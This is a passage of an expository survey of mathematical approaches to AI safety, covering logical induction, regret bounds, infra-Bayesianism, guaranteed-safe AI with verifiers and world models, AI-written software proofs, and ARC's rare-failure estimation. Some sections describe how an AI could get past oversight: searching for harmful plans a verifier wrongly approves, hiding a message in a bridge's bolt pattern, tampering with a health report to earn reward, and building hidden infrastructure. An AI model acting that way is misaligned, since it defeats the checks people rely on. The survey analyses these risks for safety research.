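People often have to act before a mathematical claim has been proved or disproved, so they need a reasonable degree of confidence in it. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A more sensible probability for someone who has not computed the digit is 10%.

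Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is P_n(φ). Each day, a slow deductive process publishes new theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. Each trader is a polynomial-time program, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

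This condition has many consequences. Suppose the market prices "this program outputs 0" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1, because the two claims cannot both be true. If the same mispricing recurred for an endless series of programs, the trader's profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore eventually add up to about $1 or less, possibly long before anyone can run the programs. A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents, a trader selling one share a day would pay out a dollar about every tenth day and gain 10 cents a day on average. The price must approach 10 cents, provided no polynomial-time trader can predict the digits better than chance.

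A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence can state that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower than that, the sentence would be true and buyers would profit, and if it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and sellers would profit. The price therefore settles near 50 cents, without contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its future prices more than its current ones. This is a graded form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that acts only on proofs.

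The five researchers' shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the central theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

The guarantee is purely asymptotic. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. No program can compute, for every sentence, a day by which the price will be within 25 cents of its final value. Such a program could separate provable sentences, whose final price is $1, from refutable ones, whose final price is zero, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the convergence bounds are poor and the algorithm is "ultimately impractical".

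A version for trained networks would have to specify a class of questions, a set of traders and a deadline, then show that no trader in the set could make much money from the network's stated probabilities by that deadline. No such result exists. Combining logical induction with decision theory is unfinished even for ideal agents. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, which is a problem for a decision theory that relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. They list extra conditions that might help, but only as conjectures.

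### Regret

Theorems about learning often do cover a finite run. They usually bound the learner's regret, which is how much reward it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed had it known its environment. If a learner chooses among the same options for T rounds, its regret is

R(T) = T · μ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, r_t is the reward in round t, and E stands for the expected value.

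If a red slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and a blue one pays $1 on 50%, a player who always chooses blue will make on average 10 cents a round less than one who always chooses red, or $1,000 less over 10,000 rounds. This shortfall is called regret. Good learning algorithms keep the regret over T rounds on the order of √(2T), whatever the two machines' payout rates are. That is about $141 over 10,000 rounds, or 1.4 cents a round, and about $1,414 over a million rounds, or 0.14 cents a round.

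The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar machines apart. If the rates differ by Δ, it takes about 1/Δ² plays to detect the difference, and each play on the wrong machine loses Δ, so the learner loses about 1/Δ before identifying the better machine. This loss grows as Δ shrinks, but it can't exceed TΔ, the loss from playing the wrong machine for all T rounds. The two amounts are equal when Δ is 1/√T, where both are √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the hardest case is a difference of about one percentage point, for which the learner loses about 100.

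Mathematicians have proved similar bounds for learners whose actions change the state of their environment. Some of the algorithms run in polynomial time, including ones for environments that depend linearly on known features. Deep networks have to learn their own features during training, and no such bound is known for the networks that developers use. The existing bounds also rest on two assumptions that would not hold for an AI system deployed in the real world.

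### Traps and missing hypotheses

The usual regret bounds assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme, gives an example where it cannot. The learner chooses once between a left door and a right door, and must stay in the room it enters. In one possible world, the left room gives a reward of 1 every round and the right room gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. If the learner picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so the average regret per round in that world stays at 1/2 or above however long the learner runs, because it finds out which world it is in only after it can no longer change rooms.

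Learning theorists call such irreversible steps traps, and usually rule them out by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other. This makes their results less useful for alignment, because the assumption excludes the mistakes that people most want to prevent. Even a world that has no traps and is simple to describe can take very long to learn. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the correct password of 20 binary digits, with each wrong attempt starting the entry over. The learner can always try again, the rules take only a few lines to state, and the reward is never more than about 20 key presses away. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so a learner needs about half a million attempts on average.

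The other assumption is realizability: the truth must be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the learner knows that the blue machine pays on 30% of plays, and believes that the red machine pays on either 90% or 20%, with equal probability. Red's true rate is 50%. The learner starts on red. Five wins and five losses would put the odds at about 18 to 1 in favour of 20%, since a 90% machine would rarely lose so often. Eventually the learner switches to blue, gets no further evidence about red, and stays with blue forever, confident that red pays on only 20% of plays. On average, it wins 0.2 fewer times per round than it would on red, or about 2,000 fewer times over 10,000 rounds.

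Adding more hypotheses would solve the problem for slot machines, but not for an agent in the physical world. The physical world contains the agent itself, people, and machines at least as complicated as the agent, so no set of hypotheses that the agent can compute with will include a complete description of it.

### Sets of distributions

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to weaken this assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and is true as long as reality stays within the set. The agent judges each action by the worst case:

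E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over all distributions μ in the set Ψ

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe well enough how a cup moves when the robot pushes it, but the people in the house are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did yesterday. A hypothesis can specify fixed probabilities for the cup, allow a wide range of behaviour for the people, and still be true despite being incomplete.

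Appel and Kosoy compare the learner's reward with the best amount that the true hypothesis guarantees. If f(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a under that hypothesis, the robust regret is

R(T) = max ( T · max f(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] )

The outer maximum runs over all environments that fit the hypothesis, including hostile ones that adapt to the learner's past actions, and the inner maximum runs over the actions.

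Appel and Kosoy's algorithm borrows the market from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose wealth measures the hypothesis's credibility. The algorithm chooses its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor that reliably profited would eventually hold more than this total, which is impossible, so no bettor can keep profiting from the forecasts. The forecasts can still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecast is 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the forecasts overestimate the rewards.

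For tasks that come in separate episodes, they obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), leaving out logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so theirs is better in the long run. Rewards are scaled so that the learner can lose at most about 1 per episode, which already limits total regret to about T. In a toy problem with ten states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, the new bound falls below that limit only after some 400,000 episodes. A system that sees images has astronomically many states, so it would need far more episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can reach √T. It could serve at best as the impractical algorithm in Kosoy's Plan B.

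The sets also do not remove traps. In Appel and Kosoy's setting each episode starts afresh, so a fatal step ruins only one episode. Without such resets, a learner could put both worlds of the two-door example into a single hypothesis. The guaranteed reward of either door would then be zero, so either choice would have zero regret, and the regret bound would not guarantee any reward above zero.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies how vagueness affects learning in a simpler setting, where the learner only predicts. Each hypothesis and each prediction is a set of possible outcomes. For example, a hypothesis about a parked car allows it to stay put or to accelerate up to some limit, because the driver's intentions are unknown. A prediction is correct if it contains what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, for any class of hypotheses, the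 lowest achievable number of mistakes over N predictions either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case does not occur in the classical theory, where each hypothesis allows only one outcome.

A learner may make many more mistakes when its hypotheses leave some outcomes open, even if the number of mistakes is still bounded. With 1,000 classical hypotheses about yes-or-no questions, a learner need make no more than nine mistakes, since each mistake can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Suppose instead that one unknown button out of 1,000 always lights a lamp when pressed, while each of the others may or may not light it. Predicting "lit or dark" for that button counts as a mistake because it is too vague, but the learner never sees anything that reveals the mistake. It therefore has to predict "lit" for every button until it sees that button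 fail, and it can make 999 mistakes this way.

Kosoy presented this work in June 2026 at the Conference on Learning Theory, whose *Conference Program* lists it in a session on bandits and online learning. The work still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, although a set-valued hypothesis is easier to satisfy than an exact one. Its learners are abstract procedures that Kosoy does not connect to neural networks.

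### A first working learner

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the theory in a program, which they present as the first proof of concept. One of their tests had two slot machines, one paying 1 on 70% of plays and the other paying 1 on 30%. In risky worlds, the better-paying machine also occasionally cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case. The Bayesian learners started with a fixed probability of being in a risky world. The table gives the results for Bayesian learners that always chose the machine with the highest expected reward.

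| Worlds | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian learner did no better than a Bayesian one with accurate expectations, but it did not need accurate expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, which is what a player loses by choosing the poorer machine 99 times. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe is and how little anyone knows about its probability. The experiment also does not address real traps, because a player who loses 1,000 can keep playing.

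This program is the closest infra-Bayesianism has come to a trained system, but it is still far from one. It keeps an explicit list of a few hypotheses and handles only problems in which actions do not change the state of the world. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time. They describe function approximation, which deep Q-learning uses to replace a table with a neural network, as an open problem.

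### What the user values

Even a perfect regret bound applies only to the reward the learner receives, which may not measure what a user wants. In standard theory, reward depends on what the agent observes, but people also care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An agent rewarded for low malaria numbers in a health report could earn high reward by tampering with the report.

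*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several objections to the obvious repair, which is to score each series of observations by the expected number of malaria cases given those observations. The expected number is an average over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it may not hold in the actual one. Two agents with different senses also have no common scale for comparing their aims, so it is hard even to define what it means for a machine's aims to match a person's. Kosoy therefore wants a theory in which goals refer directly to the world.

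The machine would also have to learn the user's goals, presumably in part from the user's behaviour. Any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so behaviour fits many goals equally well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued for this kind of reason that what an agent wants cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, and has outlined a method, physicalist superimitation, that is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. Kosoy describes the method as hypothesised, so it has no proof yet. An error in learning the user's values would be serious if Kosoy is right that human values are a very narrow target, shaped by accidents of evolution, and that most possible minds would not be nice by our standards.

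A completed proof would help only if its assumptions held for the machine that people build. For today's AI systems, researchers would have to check, among other things, whether training a deep network produces the kind of learner the theorems describe. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that the agenda does not focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works. Kosoy hopes that others will find one, perhaps from a direction such as singular learning theory, and that it can then be combined with the agenda's own theory.

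## Proofs that rest on a model of the world

Researchers can prove things about a system containing a deep network without a theory of deep learning, as long as the proof concerns only the system's effects on its surroundings. Similarly, a steel stop on a crane's rail keeps the crane away from the wall even if the driver is unpredictable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general proposal with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

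The world model lets the proof cover what happens outside the computer. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and issues the command "open valve 3". Whether this is safe depends on what is in the pipe, which nobody can tell from the command. Without a world model, a specification can only restrict which commands the system issues.

In the formal version, a policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Because it returns a set, it can leave parts of the world unspecified, as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), for example the probability that the plant runs for a year without a leak. The verifier calculates this number, or a range that contains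 it, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to set that permitted range by collective deliberation.

### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the two ends of each scale and one level in between.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
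|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
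| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automatic search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a reliable limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A level 1 world model is a simulator that has learned from data and that nobody can inspect. A level 4 model has been proved to be a correct simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 suits purely mathematical properties that hold in every possible world, such as a program always sorting its input correctly. It doesn't suit questions like whether a valve is safe to open, which depends on the plant.

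At level 1 for specifications, a panel of people judges the system by intuition. At level 2, an AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 4 combines formal logic with networks that have learned to recognise human concepts. At level 6, people write out comprehensive safety properties by hand.

A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every possible input, which is an asymptotic guarantee. A level 8 verifier also quantifies how much it has left uncovered after a finite run. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is certain to be correct relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another, since even a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

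### Certificates

A verifier often works with a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check, and whose existence proves a property. Take a water tank 100 cm deep, with a controller that tries to keep the level at 50 cm. Let x be the distance from 50. Each minute the controller halves x, while rain and use change the level by some amount d of at most 10 cm either way:

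x′ = x/2 + d, with −10 ≤ d ≤ 10

The tank starts somewhere between 30 and 70 cm, and the owner wants to know that it will never overflow or run dry. Simulations can try only some sequences of weather. The function B(x) = x² − 400, called a barrier function, covers them all. It is zero or negative when x is between −20 and 20, and positive otherwise. Three facts complete the proof:

- B is zero or negative at every starting level.
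- B is positive at both disasters, where x is 50 or −50.
- If B is zero or negative now, it will be so a minute later, because x′ is at most 20/2 + 10 = 20 in either direction.

The level therefore never leaves the range from 30 to 70 cm.

A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system settles down, because its value steadily falls, like stored energy draining away. Here the function is x². If there is no rain or use, it falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the level approaches 50 cm from any starting point.

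The barrier proof depends on the world model's limit of 10 cm a minute. If that limit is wrong, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. For example, if the tank is at 70 cm and a storm adds 40 cm in one minute, x becomes 10 + 40 = 50, which is an overflow.

In this example, anyone can find the certificate with a little algebra. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, writing one by hand would be hopeless. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes training a second network to serve as the certificate. A small program checks the result, so nobody has to trust the training. The check must cover every state the grid could be in.

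### When the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, each action has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. Over a million actions, the total chance of harm is at most

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000

This limit holds whether or not the actions are independent. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that the proof is worthless in that case. The limit becomes

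0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the model. Even a proof that reduced the risk of every action to zero would lower the limit only to 1%. Halving the chance of a wrong model would lower it to about 0.6%.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a million steps and an ε of one in a million, this bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in a hundred million. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, establishing such a low error rate would take about 300 million observed steps without a mismatch.

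These formulas assume that the model's errors come up at random, but an AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find them much more often. If one plan in a million is harmful but gets past the verifier, a system that examines a billion plans will come across about a thousand such plans. A system that has a harmful goal can then choose one, and a system with no such goal may also choose one if the same error makes the plan look unusually effective.

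Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching the surroundings for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a simpler backup controller when they appear. This helps only if the signs appear before the harm does. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, which keeps n small.

### Can the world be modelled?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world, and that no engineered system in physical use has a guarantee as strong as the proposal requires. The nearest examples cover much less. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in its onboard software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson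 cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating that risk alone would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the body together for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 modeled 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A Google project took several years to map about a millionth of one human brain.

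One commenter on the essay replied that Dickson had attacked a more extreme claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since they write of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A controller that checks every order against a list of known genomes could come with such a proof without a model of the body, though it would not protect against new pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that agent.

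Steve Omohundro, who helped write the proposal, replied in the comments that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Other commenters debated this. One held that a magically powerful computer could calculate the freezing point of water from the theory alone. Another answered that engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, rely on measurements, and overbuild their systems to suppress the effects that the approximations miss. The first commenter conceded that the second was probably right about formal verification.

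Even a usable theory of physics would not be enough for a guarantee, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what their cells contain, and nobody can deduce that from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and would infer such facts cautiously from data, so this part of a guarantee would have to rest on statistics.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is that the model should only limit what people might do, and the verifier should check every possibility within those limits. This avoids having to predict people but makes the system very cautious. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, it is impossible to prove that the car can safely pass close to one at that speed. To make the car useful, the modeller has to exclude some things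 that pedestrians occasionally do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios. This does not show that the models a verifier needs are possible. An AI system carrying out a plan has to predict only that plan's results, but a verifier's model has to cover every plan the system might choose, and ideally people should be able to inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so critics can look for the false ones.

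### Can harm be specified?

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the level people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a household robot does nothing while its owner has a heart attack, and the outcome has a utility of 0.1. Calling an ambulance would have led to a utility of 0.6. If the default is what would have happened in a house without a robot, its utility is also 0.1, so the robot did no harm. If the default is what a competent carer would have achieved, its utility is 0.6, so the robot did harm. The definition is exact, but choosing the default requires a moral judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

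If harm is measured by a substitute, such as the number of recorded injuries, a capable system can lower the number without making anyone safer. The malaria figures in the previous section have the same weakness. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A commenter who replied to Omohundro described a problem that arises even when every term is exact. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But the program might also send ordinary requests to a database server on the internet, in an exact order that triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover harmful effects on every other system, and the verifier does not have those systems' code. Forbidding all outside effects would be easy to specify but would make the program useless. The commenter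 expected the same problem to be much worse for DNA, because biology is less well understood than software.

Omohundro wants engineers to design systems for verification from the start, so it does not matter that no method can verify every possible program. Omohundro aims to protect the infrastructure that an AI system might attack, which is a narrower goal than ensuring safe behaviour in general. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a secret key never to leave a chip. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem.

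### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that it matches the machine described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. An inspector might have to take it apart and study designs that the maker prefers to keep private. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot carry out such an inspection. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive, continuous inspection, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for evidence that rival companies or countries could check with very little trust in one another.

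Software is easier in this respect, because anyone who has both files can compare them bit by bit. The hardware can still break the proof's assumptions. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited physical weaknesses to hack formally verified systems. They propose formally verified hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. Ammann accepts that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question, and treats this as an open problem.

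### How the British programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, based its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, on these ideas. The original plan, published in early 2024, centred on gatekeepers, verified systems that let an AI system's output through only if it comes with evidence of safety. The programme was meant to show that AI could be useful under such guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

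In November 2025 ARIA stopped a planned £18 million machine-learning strand, which would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably soon exist anyway. Dalrymple had already thought that ARIA would probably find no suitable team. The agency moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

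By May 2026 Ammann was the director. According to the programme's new thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter.

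A gatekeeper restricts what an AI system can do, while a verified firewall protects a water system from attackers of any kind and leaves the AI system unchanged. The programme also relies on AI systems that nobody has verified. A checker can reject faulty proofs from these systems, but the systems will also help write specifications, and people may overlook an omission there. Ammann says that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

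### Proofs that AI can now write

Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The effort required has changed now that an AI model can write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes.

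In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the proofs. Claude started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many varied inputs to check for crashes. It turned each test into a specification requiring the program to exit normally on every permitted input, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually.

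*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, as *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains.

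A library that meets these specifications can still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression program that turned every file into blanks would meet them, because it would not crash. For the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows its published standard. The test programs are single-threaded and use a library only in certain ways, so the proofs do not cover other uses.

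The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Many laptops and servers use x86 processors, and a library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions that needs its own proof. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Experts and frontier models worked on the proof together.

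These limits make it hard to compare costs with seL4. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

Dickson had similarly thought that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling and specification. The October proofs avoided most of that work. Their world consists of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and can describe exactly, and their specifications came from tests that programmers had already written.

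### Proofs about the AI itself

None of these proofs is about Claude. They would be just as valid if a hostile AI system had written them, so they are useful even to people who do not trust Claude. For the same reason, they are not evidence of how Claude will behave in its next task. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports AI-written verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety.

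A gatekeeper connects the two kinds of proof by treating each action as a product to check. If every output of an AI system must pass the gatekeeper, proofs about the outputs also limit what the system can do, whatever its aims are. This suits outputs with narrow, measurable effects, such as power grid settings, but a chatbot's output affects a person's mind, and nobody has a specification that separates useful persuasion from manipulation. Even for a narrow output, the check can miss something. An AI system could design a bridge that meets every structural requirement and hide a message in the pattern of the bolts, and a verifier that checks only the structure would approve it.

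Researchers can also try to prove something about what a network has learned. Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that does the same job. Tegmark's group then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. This proof covers only the program, so the researchers would also have to prove that the network always agrees with it, or else use the program in the network's place.

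This method works only if the network's skill can be written as a program simple enough for people or proof tools to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, so it may often be easier to model an AI system's world than the system itself. They add that only experience in each domain can settle which is easier. The world of an AI system that works among people has no equivalent of the rules of chess, and a model of that world would have to include the people.

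## Estimates of rare failures from a network's structure

Few trained networks reduce to a program simple enough for a proof, and running a network on random inputs reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants to estimate a network's failure rate from its weights, even if nobody has seen the network fail. Such a method would give weaker guarantees than a proof but reveal more about rare failures than sampling does.

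ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a use for such a calculation. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. It could be a group of AI models that spend a long time investigating each output. For an AI system M and a distribution D of inputs x, the chance of a catastrophe is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

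One program would search for distributions that raise p while the developers train M to lower it. Sampling is a poor way to measure p here, because if catastrophes happen once in a billion inputs, nearly every sample is a 0 and the training procedure gets almost no signal.

### Reasons without proofs

Mathematicians often know why something should be true without having a proof. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If p and p + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by two, which grows without limit as N increases. This argument convinces most mathematicians that there are infinitely many such pairs, but it is not a proof, because p and p + 2 are not independent.

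Arguments of this kind can go wrong, and a better description of the system can correct them. Take a circuit that outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is independently true half the time. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so treating the two conditions as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both conditions.

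A heuristic explanation is a description of a system's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the system's behaviour. The algorithm treats parts as independent unless the description gives a reason not to. ARC does not yet have a formal definition of a heuristic explanation. It expects the explanation of a large network to be about as big as the network and just as unreadable, so only an algorithm would use it. Most other research on the insides of networks aims for explanations that people can understand.

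The approach works only if such explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, describes the underlying belief that when a calculation has a surprising result, people have eventually understood why in essentially every case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

Eric Neyman of ARC turned part of it into a precise claim, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the statement that C never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, then 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. In a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. About 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that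 none would is around 1 in 10^445. If P(C) is true of some circuit anyway, there ought to be a reason. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checking program V exists with two properties:

- For every circuit C with P(C) true, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept C.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The 99% threshold makes this weaker than requiring a proof. If V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false, the advice would amount to a short proof of P(C). If such proofs existed for every circuit for which P(C) is true, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

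If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in very improbable ways for no reason that any fast program could recognise, and trained networks might do so too. If it is true, the advice exists, but someone still has to find it and turn it into an estimate. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, considers the general principle dubious. The Hadamard conjecture, a simple claim about square tables of +1s and −1s, is an awkward case for the principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

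### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave itself a standard for how good its estimates should be. If someone averages N random runs of a network, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle holds that for every type of network M there is an estimator G that does at least as well in about the same computing time, given suitable advice π about the network's structure:

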